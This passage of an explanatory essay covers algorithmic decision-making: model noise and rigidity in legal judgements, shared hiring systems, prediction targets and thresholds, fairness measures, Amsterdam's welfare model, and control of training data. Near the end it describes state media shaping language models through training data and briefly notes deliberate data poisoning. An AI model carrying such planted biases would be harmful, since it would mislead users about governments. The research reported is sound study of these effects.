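Other experiments also found that models are less noisy. For *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) collected about 50,000 decisions from three models, members of the public and legal professionals, including judges. In each case, a legal rule conflicted with circumstances that might justify an exception. The models were far more consistent than the people but also more rigid, much as GPT-4o had followed precedent in Posner and Saran's experiment. Applying a rule this rigidly is fair only if the rule accounts for everything relevant to whether two cases are alike.

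Models can also have consistent leanings. *Machine Learning Models in Parole Decision-Making*, a pilot study of 150 cases, found that Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini agreed with the human decisions only 56% to 68% of the time and leaned towards rehabilitation. NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors* describes models that acted as jurors in sexual assault cases. They varied less than human jurors and had a higher threshold for conviction, but showed the same psychological biases. *Is Artificial Intelligence Fair for All?* analysed 3,236 sentencing recommendations from six models and found that the models recommended longer sentences on average for heterosexual defendants than for LGBTQ defendants. Prompts reduced this difference but did not remove it.

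Agreement between several models is not reliable evidence that they are right. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) tested this with cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three models and three people graded legal reasoning that other models had written. The model graders agreed with each other far more than the human graders did, but their shared pattern of grades did not match human judgement. The human grades for comprehensiveness also had almost no correlation with whether the model that wrote the reasoning had predicted the court's decision correctly.

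### Small changes that alter the answer

In his Oxford talk, Sunstein said that algorithms eliminate noise by definition. This is true of a fixed formula, which always gives the same score to the same record. But language models usually generate text partly at random, and suppliers replace the models every few months, so the same question can get different answers.

Carissa Chen, then a fellow at Harvard Law School, asked 16 commercial models 100 questions about the ordinary meaning of legal texts, in more than 800,000 queries. Adding an irrelevant remark, such as "red is the best colour in the world", could change whether a model called a tomato a vegetable. Answers also changed over time. Her questions were about the meaning of words, not guilt or punishment, but a case can depend on what a word means. Kevin Newsom, an American appeals judge, had consulted ChatGPT about whether installing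 an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping".

The order in which a model reads two answers can also affect which one it chooses. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) asked 16 models to choose the better of two answers, then swapped the order and asked again. The median model changed its choice 9% of the time on an easier set of general questions and 17% of the time on a harder set. GPT-4o-mini changed its choice 38% of the time on the harder set. Two of the newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, changed their choices less often on the harder set than on the easier one, so this fault may shrink as models improve.

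A court could reduce this noise by keeping to one version of a model, running each case several times with the arguments in different orders, and taking the most common result. The model could still be swayed by persuasive writing. *Research raises concerns about impact on justice systems of using AI* (The Irish Times, 2026) describes an experiment in which the legal scholar Oisin Suttle and a co-author had AI advocates argue real appeal cases before AI judges. Stronger advocate models won 58% to 71% of the cases, compared with the 50% expected in an even contest.

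Good lawyers presumably win more often before human judges too, so these figures alone don't show that AI judges are easier to persuade. But if every court used the same model, a wealthy litigant could test thousands of versions of an argument on it and submit the one that won most often, which no litigant can do with a human judge.

### Rejection by every employer

A job applicant can benefit from disagreement among employers because she can apply to many and needs only one to accept her, whereas a defendant normally gets one sentence from one court. Suppose that ten employers each wrongly reject a suitable applicant with probability 0.3. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million. If they all use the same system and threshold, they all make the same error, and the chance is 30%.

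Suitable applicants to ten employers get three wrongful rejections each on average, whether the employers decide independently or share one system. When employers decide independently, almost every suitable applicant gets some offers, but when they share a system, 70% get ten offers and 30% get none.

The figure of 6 in a million for independent employers is too low, because people share prejudices and read the same CVs. Suppose that one suitable applicant in ten has a long gap in her work history, and that each employer wrongly rejects such applicants nine times out of ten. If the overall rate of wrongful rejection is still 30%, about 3.5% of suitable applicants are rejected by all the employers. That share is thousands of times higher than 6 in a million, though still far below 30%.

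In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that arbitrary decisions become a moral problem when the same arbitrary rule, or different systems built from the same data, shut a person out of a broad range of opportunities. They think a single firm's arbitrary decision does not usually wrong the person it rejects just because it is arbitrary. On this view, the result can be unjust even if no single employer does anything seriously wrong, which also means that no single employer has much reason to look for the problem.

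Employers can also lose from sharing a system. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), using a mathematical model in which two firms hire in turn from the same applicants. If both use the same algorithm, the second firm has to take the algorithm's second choice. If the second firm uses a separate, somewhat less accurate evaluator, it can often hire that evaluator's first choice, who may be a better candidate. Each firm can still do best for itself by choosing the algorithm, even when the two firms together would make better hires if neither used it.

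Different systems can reject the same people. In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues compared the number of people whom every model failed with the number expected by chance. Models that shared training data reliably failed more of the same people. When the researchers adapted one general-purpose model to different tasks, the results were mixed and depended on how they adapted it.

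Buying from different suppliers might reduce shared errors, but the evidence on current language models is mixed. Yaniv Dover and Valeria Lerman simulated more than 43,000 decisions on matters such as loans and donations, and found that one model sometimes rewarded a trait that another penalised, according to GlobeNewswire's *The Hidden Logic Behind AI's Judgments of People* (2026). But *Comparing AI and Human judges* (2026), a pilot study of real criminal cases, found that different models recommended similar sentences. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Elliot Kim and colleagues, found that on one large set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. An employer that switches supplier may therefore avoid some shared errors but keep many others.

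A shared system can still be worth having if it is much more accurate. If it cut the rate of wrongful rejection from 30% to 5%, suitable applicants would average 0.5 wrongful rejections per ten applications instead of three. But 5% of suitable applicants would get no offers, because the same system would reject every application they made.

### Correcting a shared error

Defenders of shared systems reply that someone can find a shared error once and correct it everywhere. HMRC's Child Benefit checks support this argument, because restoring the missing payroll check removed the same fault from every later case. Parents noticed when their money stopped and could prove they were eligible, and HMRC had the power to change the rule.

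Hiring often lacks these conditions. A rejected applicant may not know that software scored her, let alone that ten employers used the same product. The employers don't learn how she would have done in the job, which is the selective-labels problem. If employers choose separately, one of them may hire her and discover that the others were wrong, but if they all follow the same system, nobody hires her and nobody gets the evidence that would expose the error.

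The supplier is better placed to notice, because its records may show that the same person has failed ten times. But its customers are the employers, who still fill their vacancies, so it has little commercial reason to check. A regulator would need the supplier's records to investigate, since each employer holds only its own.

Improving a system does not necessarily help the people whom every system misclassifies. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning* (2023), by Connor Toups and colleagues, examined commercial systems for text, images and speech. When one system improved, most of the benefit went to people whom a competing system already classified correctly.

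Employers could instead deliberately keep some variation. Shomik Jain, Kathleen Creel and Ashia Wilson argued in 2024 that institutions which use machine learning to allocate scarce resources should often include an element of chance. Suppose that each of the ten employers interviews a random 5% of the applicants whom the shared system rejects, and that interviewers always recognise a suitable candidate. The chance that all ten reject a suitable candidate falls from 30% to about 18%. The employers also learn how some of the rejected applicants perform, which gives them the evidence they need to correct the system.

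This brings back some noise, because two applicants with identical records can get different answers. That may be acceptable in hiring, since a rejected applicant can try another employer. It is much harder to justify in sentencing, where a defendant given the longer sentence can't choose another court.

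## Choosing what the system predicts and when it acts

A caseworker who decides whether to investigate a claim also decides, usually implicitly, what counts as suspicious and how many honest claimants she is willing to investigate to catch a dishonest one. When the decision is automated, whoever specifies the system still makes these judgements, but in advance and for every case, by choosing a target to predict, a threshold for acting and a way of measuring fairness between groups.

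### Predicting cost instead of illness

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex conditions extra attention from nurses and doctors. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use software to decide who would benefit most. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers and colleagues examined one of the most widely used tools.

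The researchers studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Unlike most outsiders, they could see the algorithm's input data, its scores and what happened to the patients afterwards. The algorithm used one year's insurance claims, but not race, to predict a patient's total medical costs in the next year. The hospital automatically selected patients scoring in the top 3% for the programme and asked family doctors to consider the rest of the top 45%.

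The algorithm predicted cost well for both groups. Among patients with the highest 5% of scores, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But at the cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than for White patients with the same number of conditions, and the researchers suggest barriers to care and lower trust in doctors as likely reasons. Scores based on predicted cost therefore understated how ill Black patients were relative to White patients.

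The researchers then trained three new models in the same way, changing only the target. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Target | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

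Predicting chronic conditions instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected, and the selected patients still accounted for much of the future spending. In a separate simulation, Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier White patients above the original algorithm's cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the cutoff were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients above the cutoff from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which nobody knows in advance, so the table better shows what a new target can achieve.

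The manufacturer used its own data on 3.7 million patients to confirm the bias. It then worked with the researchers on a prediction target that combined health with cost, which reduced one measure of the bias by 84%. In a later study, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, the difference between Black and White high-risk patients disappeared when chronic conditions replaced cost, although differences remained among patients at lower risk.

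Cost had some advantages as a target because insurers record it precisely, health has no single measure, and one purpose of the programmes is to save money. But choosing cost put saving money ahead of finding the sickest patients, and a developer who checked only how well the algorithm predicted cost would not have noticed this.

### Bad objectives and broken systems

In *The means of prediction and the production function of AI*, the economist Maximilian Kasy (2025) defines AI as a system that maximises some measurable objective. He argues that most disputes about AI are over the objective itself, rather than the system's failure to achieve it, because people want different things and automated decisions create winners and losers. One of his examples is software that screens out job applicants who seem likely to join a union, and those applicants have more reason to object the better it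 works.

In a review of Kasy's book, the economist David Autor (2026) calls this view "almost self-evidently correct". But many cases do not fit it so easily. Michigan falsely accused 40,000 people of unemployment fraud, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). HMRC's Child Benefit checks also cut off parents it had meant to keep paying. Someone who fully shared these agencies' aim of reducing fraud could still object to both systems.

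In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argue more broadly that systems that use machine learning to predict what individuals will do, and then base decisions on those predictions, fail by the standards used to justify them. If they are right, agreeing on objectives would leave much of the problem unsolved.

The hospital algorithm has elements of both. Its stated purpose was to find patients with complex health needs, so predicting cost looks like a mistake, and the manufacturer was willing to correct it. But the programme has limited places, so giving one to a sicker Black patient means a healthier White patient loses out, and a hospital that mainly wants lower bills has a reason to prefer predicting cost.

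Kasy supports his claim with examples rather than a count of disputes, so "typically" is hard to assess. His argument is more convincing for the disagreements that remain after engineers fix the faults. It also helps explain why some faults last, since an agency has less reason to look for errors when they harm other people rather than the agency.

### When to act on a score

Even people who agree on the target can disagree about how sure an institution should be before it acts. Suppose that a claim has probability p of being overpaid. Let C1 be the cost of acting wrongly, by stopping a correct payment, and let C2 be the cost of wrongly not acting, by letting an overpayment continue. If correct decisions cost nothing, the expected costs are:

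Stop the payment: (1 − p) × C1

Let it continue: p × C2

Stopping the payment is better when (1 − p) × C1 is less than p × C2. Adding p × C1 to both sides gives C1 < p × (C1 + C2), so the office should act when:

p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

If the benefits office thinks missing an overpayment is four times as bad as wrongly stopping a payment, the two errors have weights of 4 and 1, and the threshold is 1/5, or 0.2. If it thinks wrongly stopping a payment is four times as bad, the threshold is 4/5, or 0.8.

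The difference is large enough to reverse what the office should do with its 1,240 flagged claims, even though the system's predictions stay the same. Of those claims, 280 are overpaid and 960 are correct. Suppose the office has to treat them all alike. With the first set of costs, stopping every payment costs 960 and letting them all continue costs 280 × 4 = 1,120, so the office should stop them. With the costs reversed, stopping them costs 960 × 4 = 3,840 and letting them continue costs 280, so the office should let them continue.

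The data can't show how much harm each kind of error does. When an office wrongly stops a payment, it may lose an hour of staff time, while the claimant may lose her home. If the office counts only the hour, it will set the threshold for stopping payments much too low. The harm also depends on the action, so an office could reasonably ask for a document at a probability of 0.2 but refuse to stop a payment below 0.8.

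In criminal justice, the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova cites estimates that missing a future offender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as wrongly rating someone high risk. These ratios imply thresholds of about 28% and 6%, so a defendant with a 10% chance of re-offending would be rated high risk under the second but not the first. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means the second outcome is ten times as bad as letting one guilty person escape, the threshold would be about 91%. But Blackstone was writing about punishing people for past crimes, where most people think a mistake is much worse.

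Every threshold implies a ratio between how bad the two kinds of error are, even if the institution has never discussed it. A developer who flags every case that is more likely than not to have the target outcome is using a threshold of 0.5, which treats the two errors as equally bad. The formula also assumes that the score is a true probability and that an error is equally bad whichever claimant it affects. If the office can investigate only 200 claims a month, its staffing will set the threshold instead, but choosing how many staff to employ is also a decision about how much error to accept.

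### Incompatible measures of fairness

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. It had data from Broward County, Florida, where Black defendants who did not re-offend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating meant the same thing for both groups, because similar shares of Black and White defendants with that rating went on to re-offend. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both claims could be true, and that the second helped to cause the first. Her argument rests on an identity that holds for any group:

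FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

- FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of people without the target whom the system flags.
- p is the base rate, the share of the whole group who have the target. (In the threshold rule, p was one person's probability.)
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who have the target.
- TPR, the true-positive rate, is the share of people with the target whom the system flags.

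Suppose two groups have 1,000 members each, and the system has a PPV of 0.8 and a TPR of 0.6 in both. Half of the members re-offend in one group, and a fifth do in the other.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Re-offend | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged (60% of these) | 300 | 120 |
| All flagged (so that 80% are correct) | 375 | 150 |
| Wrongly flagged | 75 | 30 |
| Do not re-offend | 500 | 800 |
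| False-positive rate | 15% | 3.75% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, and the system flags the same share of re-offenders in each. But it is four times as likely to flag someone who will not re-offend if that person belongs to the first group. If each flag adds 12 months to a sentence, people who would not have re-offended serve an extra 1.8 months on average in the first group and 0.45 months in the second.

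A court could equalise the false-positive rates while keeping the PPV at 0.8, but the TPR in the first group would have to fall from 60% to 15%, so the system would miss most of that group's re-offenders. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect. In Chouldechova's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants re-offended. With equal PPV and TPR, that difference alone would make the false-positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. COMPAS also identified a larger share of Black re-offenders than of White re-offenders, which widened the gap in false-positive rates.

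People tend to favour the measure that matches their own position. A judge deciding about a flagged defendant wants to know how often flags are right, while a man who is not going to re-offend wants to know how likely he is to be flagged. Which errors are unfair also depends on what a flag leads to. In the hospital programme it brings extra care, so the unfairness lies in missing people who need it. Base rates come from records, such as arrests, that may already be biased, so a system can satisfy any of these measures and still reproduce that bias.

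### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried harder than most cities to build a fair system. In 2019 it began designing Smart Check, a model for selecting which welfare applications to investigate. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes. They found nothing wrong in more than half of the applications they investigated. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of the cases it investigated, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups.

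Smart Check learned from about 3,400 past investigations. It scored each application on 15 facts, such as the applicant's assets and previous benefits, and flagged those with scores above 0.56. Its developers left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided stand-ins for them such as postcodes. They also chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect.

The first version of Amsterdam's welfare fraud model still treated groups differently. The city gave the model and test results to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom. Its audit, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, lists four measures for applicants with and without Dutch nationality.

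| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures and against Dutch applicants by the fourth. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups.

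That is a reasonable aim, but it doesn't give every innocent applicant the same chance of avoiding a flag. The table implies that, by the city's labels, about 47% of the Dutch and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants needed investigating. If the city had reduced wrongful flags to 13.7% of all non-Dutch applicants, those who needed no investigation would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for their Dutch counterparts.

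To correct the model, the developers gave more weight in training to past cases of Western applicants who had needed investigation and non-Western applicants who had not, and less weight to the others. This removed most of the difference on the city's chosen measure, but the gap in how often flags were wrong grew, and so did the gap between parents and other applicants. Lighthouse Reports calls such trade-offs mathematically inevitable, but Chouldechova proved only that groups can't be equal on all the measures at once when their base rates differ. A more accurate model can still narrow several gaps together.

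The strongest opposition came from the Participation Council, a committee of 15 that included benefit recipients and their advocates. Its members persuaded the city to drop some variables. In March 2022 they called for an end to the project, arguing that it was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Adjusting the weights could not resolve that objection, and the city went ahead with the project.

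In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. It flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly any better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also changed direction. Women were now 22% more likely than men to get a wrongful flag, and Dutch applicants were more likely to get one than non-Dutch applicants.

The threshold was probably part of the problem. The city had labelled more than half of the training cases as needing investigation, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. If half of the training cases and 7% of real applications deserved investigation, and the two sets were otherwise alike, a score of 0.56 would mean only about a 9% chance that an application deserved investigation. Raising the threshold could have reduced the number of flags, but Lighthouse Reports found the reversal of the bias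 harder to explain.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023, and the city shelved the project the following autumn, as Lighthouse Reports recounts in *The Limits of Ethical AI*. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultants Deloitte. It had hoped to save €2.4 million a year. Some staff had wanted another 12 months to improve the model. Ending the project meant returning to caseworkers who, by the city's analysis, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

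Smart Check partly supports both sides of the argument about Kasy's claim. It failed to do what the city wanted, and critics also rejected the aim. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. That system would have used the same methods with a different target and had different supporters.

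### Visible choices and hidden ones

Amsterdam's failure gives defenders of automation some support. The city measured its caseworkers' bias because it needed something to compare the model with. A caseworker can't say exactly what threshold she uses, but Smart Check had a written threshold, a list of 15 facts and a stated measure of fairness, so outsiders could test each of them and argue for something else. Kasy believes the public can debate such choices because a system's objective is much easier to understand than its technical details.

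In practice, these choices are often made during technical work, where few of the people they affect will see them. Members of Amsterdam's city council learned about Smart Check only in the month its pilot was due to start. Councillor Elisabeth IJmker worried that the project's many protocols had obscured political questions, such as when profiling is justified. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) is harsher, arguing that a false appearance of objectivity makes bias seem legitimate and erodes accountability.

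Even a public register may leave out the important choices. Amsterdam's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, describes the data and the human checks but gives neither the threshold nor the measure of fairness. The entry, last updated in September 2025, still included the claim that the model assesses applications better than staff do, nearly two years after the city stopped a pilot that showed almost no difference between them.

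Amsterdam was nevertheless unusually open. It released its code and documents as soon as Lighthouse Reports asked, while Rotterdam had never tested whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. Private developers usually keep such systems secret. Obermeyer's team could trace the hospital algorithm's bias to the outcome it was built to predict only because they had access that most researchers don't get.

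Publishing code helps experts, but most councillors and claimants can't read it. They can understand a proposed rule such as "stop a payment only when the office is at least 80% sure the payment is wrong". A council could vote on that rule before anyone starts building the system.

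## Control of the training data

A rule such as "stop a payment only when the office is at least 80% sure" leaves open how the office arrives at 80%. A system calculates that probability from past cases, so whoever supplies the cases can change who loses a payment without changing the rule. An institution can gain this power in four ways:

- choosing which cases a system learns from
- choosing how to label those cases
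- keeping data from rivals and auditors
- producing the material that other organisations train on

Kasy argues that most disputes about AI are over its objectives, and he thinks control of data helps decide whose objective is chosen. Nearly all modern AI learns from data, which also takes computing power, expertise and energy. He calls these four inputs the "means of prediction". He argues that whoever controls them chooses what a system maximises, while the people it affects have no say. His argument depends on the claims that the inputs are hard to get elsewhere and that having them is enough to decide what the system does.

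### Choosing and labelling past cases

Suppose the benefits office trains a model on 200 past claims from self-employed people. Investigators found that 20 of the claims were dishonest, 60 contained honest mistakes and 120 were correct. If the office labels only the 20 dishonest claims as problems, a new self-employed claimant about whom it knows nothing else gets a score of 20/200, or 0.1. If it also labels the 60 honest mistakes as problems, she gets 80/200, or 0.4. With a threshold of 0.2, the office investigates her only if it used the broader label.

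The choice of cases can matter just as much. Investigators may have picked those 200 claims because something looked wrong with them. Suppose the office also checks the other 800 self-employed claims from the same year and finds only 24 of them wrong. Adding those cases to the training data cuts her score from 0.4 to 104/1,000, or about 0.1. Amsterdam's welfare model probably overstated risk because it learned from applications that caseworkers had already chosen to investigate.

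An official who wants more investigations can therefore leave the 800 ordinary claims out of the training data instead of arguing for a lower threshold. The effect is similar, and a councillor who reads only the rule won't notice. An official may also leave them out without noticing, because the investigated claims are often the only ones with a known outcome.

People also label data for language models. After a model has learned from large amounts of text, the developer pays people to mark its answers as helpful or harmful, and trains it further to give answers that get good marks. Kasy thinks the owner's values enter most openly at this stage. Much of the work goes to low-paid workers in countries such as Kenya and Venezuela, some of whom spend their days reading descriptions of violence and abuse. The workers have little power over the model, because the developer decides what counts as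 helpful or harmful.

### Police records that reproduce themselves

Training data can also come from the institution's own earlier decisions. *Developing a Framework for Collective Data Rights* (Tennison, 2024) describes a scenario in which a British police force uses past crime records to decide where to patrol, and so searches more people in neighbourhoods it already polices heavily.

Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but police recorded 60 crimes in the north and 40 in the south last year because they patrolled the north more. If they now divide their patrols in proportion to recorded crime, and find crimes in proportion to their patrols, they will record 60 and 40 again every year and never learn that the districts have equal crime. If they instead send every patrol to the district with the higher total, they will record 100 crimes a year in the north and none in the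 south. The north's share of all recorded crime will rise from 60% to 80% after one year and 87% after two.

Danielle Ensign and colleagues analysed such loops mathematically in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018). They proposed giving a crime less weight the more heavily police patrolled the area where they found it. Dividing the north's 60 crimes by its 60% of the patrols, and the south's 40 by its 40%, gives 100 for each district. This works only if every district gets some patrols, since nobody can reweight crimes that no officer recorded. The loop is weaker for crimes such as burglary, which victims usually report.

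In 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran a published policing algorithm on drug crime records from Oakland, California. Surveys suggested that Black and White residents used drugs at similar rates, but the algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of White ones.

That was a simulation. In a field experiment in Los Angeles, patrols followed an algorithm's predictions on some days and crime analysts' predictions on others. Jeffrey Brantingham and colleagues reported in 2018 that the racial mix of arrests did not differ significantly between the two methods. Brantingham had helped found the company that sold the algorithm. The trial is better evidence of the algorithm's effect than a simulation, but the analysts also worked from police records, so both methods may have repeated the same errors.

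### Keeping data from rivals and auditors

In *Layered Data, Layered Power*, Radsch (2026) argues that the largest technology companies stay ahead by combining four kinds of data: records of their users, data they license, material from the open web, and synthetic data, which AI systems generate. The companies hold large stocks of data, set the terms on which others can get more, and collect new data whenever someone uses their products.

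Google trains its models on YouTube videos but has told other companies that doing so breaks YouTube's terms. The discussion site Reddit blocked other search engines after making a licensing deal with Google. Publishers worry that stopping Google from using their articles for AI will lower their ranking in its search results.

How much a rival loses by having less data depends on how much difference more data makes. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at Google DeepMind estimated a formula for language models, which Kasy uses to explain why companies raced to collect text:

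L = A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28 + L0

- L is the model's average error when it predicts the next piece of text.
- N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model.
- D is the amount of training text.
- A and B are constants.
- L0 is the error that remains however large the model and its training data become, because nobody can predict language perfectly.

Each doubling of the amount of text, D, cuts the data term, B / D^0.28, by about 18%, so halving the term takes about 12 times as much text. Researchers have kept revising such estimates, but they still find that more data helps, with diminishing returns.

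By this formula, a rival with a tenth of the leader's text would have a data term about 1.9 times as large. That is a real handicap, but the leader gains less and less from each further purchase. Radsch accepts that exclusive licences are extremely rare, and cites researchers who argue that companies can often replace one source with another. Keeping general text from rivals therefore gives a company fairly little power.

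An institution has much more control over records that only it can make. No company can buy a substitute for DWP's record of which Universal Credit claims turned out to be wrong.

Auditors need far less data than developers do, but they need the right records. Obermeyer's team exposed the hospital algorithm's racial bias using only one hospital's records. Without access to such records, outsiders may not know what to ask for.

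*People's Practices in the Face of Data Power*, by Crooks, D'Ignazio and colleagues, describes a crime prevention list in Amsterdam. Between 2016 and 2019 the city used two data models to help choose more than 300 children and young adults for the list. They included 125 who had been in contact with the police but had not been arrested or charged. The city advised officials not to say "algorithm" or name the model if a parent asked why a child was on the list, and parents who don't know that a model exists can't question the data it learned from.

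### State media in language models

An organisation with no access to a model's developer can still influence the model by publishing text that the developer will collect from the web. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether governments already have this influence. Five of its six studies were about China.

The researchers started with 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government, and 198,872 articles from an app that teaches the ideas of President Xi Jinping. They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training language models, for documents that shared long passages with these articles. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total, which is roughly 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political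 leaders or institutions, up to 24% matched. Known government or news sites supplied 12% of the matching documents, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of them.

Companies rarely publish their training data, so the researchers looked for signs that commercial models had been trained on the same articles. They gave each model the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from the articles. The models completed between 3% and 10% of the phrases correctly, at least as high a rate as for common phrases from the Chinese web.

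To test cause and effect, the researchers gave extra training to Llama 2, a model that anyone can download and modify. They trained one version on the scripted articles, another on unscripted state-controlled news on similar topics and dates, and a third on other Chinese web text. When questioned in Chinese, the version trained on 6,400 scripted articles gave a more pro-government answer than the original model nearly 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text had weaker effects. The original model answered yes when asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles it answered that China is a democracy.

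The researchers then asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and English. Nine assistants compared each pair of answers, translated into one language, without knowing which was which. They judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. For questions that were not about China, the figure was about 50%, as expected by chance. These percentages don't measure how much more favourable the answers were.

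Waight and colleagues compared 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its language. The less press freedom a country had, the more favourable commercial models' answers were to its government when the question was in the local language instead of English. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* reports the same pattern with the newer GPT-5.5 in 38 countries.

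Only the extra training gives direct evidence of cause and effect, and it used a small model that had seen little Chinese. The differences between languages could have other explanations, because people who write in Chinese may view their government more favourably for reasons unrelated to scripted news. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) found that three models' answers about the war in Ukraine also changed with the language of the question, but did not trace the difference to training data. Together, the studies make a good case that state media influences commercial models, but they can't show how much of the difference between languages it causes.

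The influence is likely to be greatest in languages with little other text online. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, found that state media supplied less than 1% of the English pages in a large web collection, but 17.8% of the Uyghur pages and 7.8% of the Belarusian ones. A high share does not always indicate propaganda, since the 7.7% found for Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian, came entirely from editorially independent broadcasters.

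This could affect decisions about individuals. An asylum officer who asks a language model about a claimant's country might get a more favourable account of its government in the local language than in English, though none of these researchers tested such a decision. People can also corrupt training data deliberately, by planting harmful material where developers will collect it, as Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur (2024) note in *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models*.

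### Why one person's refusal changes little

Kasy explains that letting people refuse to supply their own data does little to protect them. In one example, a health insurer learns to predict a disease from facts it can see about anyone.

Suppose 100,000 volunteers share their medical records. Of the 10,000 whose age, address and shopping fit a pattern, 30% develop a disease, compared with 5% of the rest. If treatment costs £20,000, an insurer expects to pay £6,000 for someone who fits the pattern and £1,000 for someone who doesn't. The insurer will charge a woman who fits the pattern for the £6,000 risk, even though she never shared her medical records.

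A volunteer can't protect the woman by dropping out. If one of the 3,000 volunteers with both the pattern and the disease had refused to take part, the insurer would have estimated the woman's risk from 2,999 cases out of 9,999, and her expected cost would have fallen by £1.40. Economists call this effect of one person's data on decisions about others a data externality.

Better privacy protection doesn't remove the externality. Differential privacy, for example, adds randomness to the results of an analysis so that nobody can tell whether a particular person's record was in the data. It would protect the volunteers, but the insurer would still learn the pattern. If the woman hid her address and shopping history, the insurer could treat her silence as a warning sign, because people without the pattern gain by revealing theirs.

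Data externalities can also help people. A doctor who knew the pattern could test the woman early, even though she had never taken part in research. A law requiring consent from everyone a pattern might affect would stop the doctor as well as the insurer. Regulating what each may do with the pattern makes more sense.

A more familiar weakness of consent is that few people read what they agree to. Crooks and colleagues recount two experiments in which Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch invited people to join a fake social network. Of 543 students, 93% accepted terms that required them to hand over their first-born child. Of 500 people aged 50 or over, 83% agreed to give up a kidney or another organ. Clearer terms might help, but a customer who read every word would still pay a price that depended on other people's data.

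### Collective governance and citizen panels

The legal scholar Salomé Viljoen argued in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021) that data law wrongly concentrates on the relationship between a person and the company that collects her data, because many of the effects fall on other people who resemble her. She can't consent or refuse for all of them. Viljoen therefore wants public institutions to decide, on behalf of everyone affected, what data may be collected and for what purposes. Such an institution could let doctors learn from volunteers' medical records but refuse access to an insurer.

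Tennison, who founded a campaign for community control of data, sets out possible rights for communities to help shape a system before an organisation uses it, find out how it works, and seek a remedy if it harms them. She also says that equality or consumer law may already be enough, and that collective rights could weaken individual ones or give power to unjust groups.

One of her own examples shows that communities can sometimes manage without new data rights. Navigation apps send drivers down residential streets, partly based on anonymous traffic data that residents cannot withhold. Some areas responded by restricting through traffic. But residents can see the cars outside their homes, whereas people who fit the insurer's pattern may never learn that they belong to a group.

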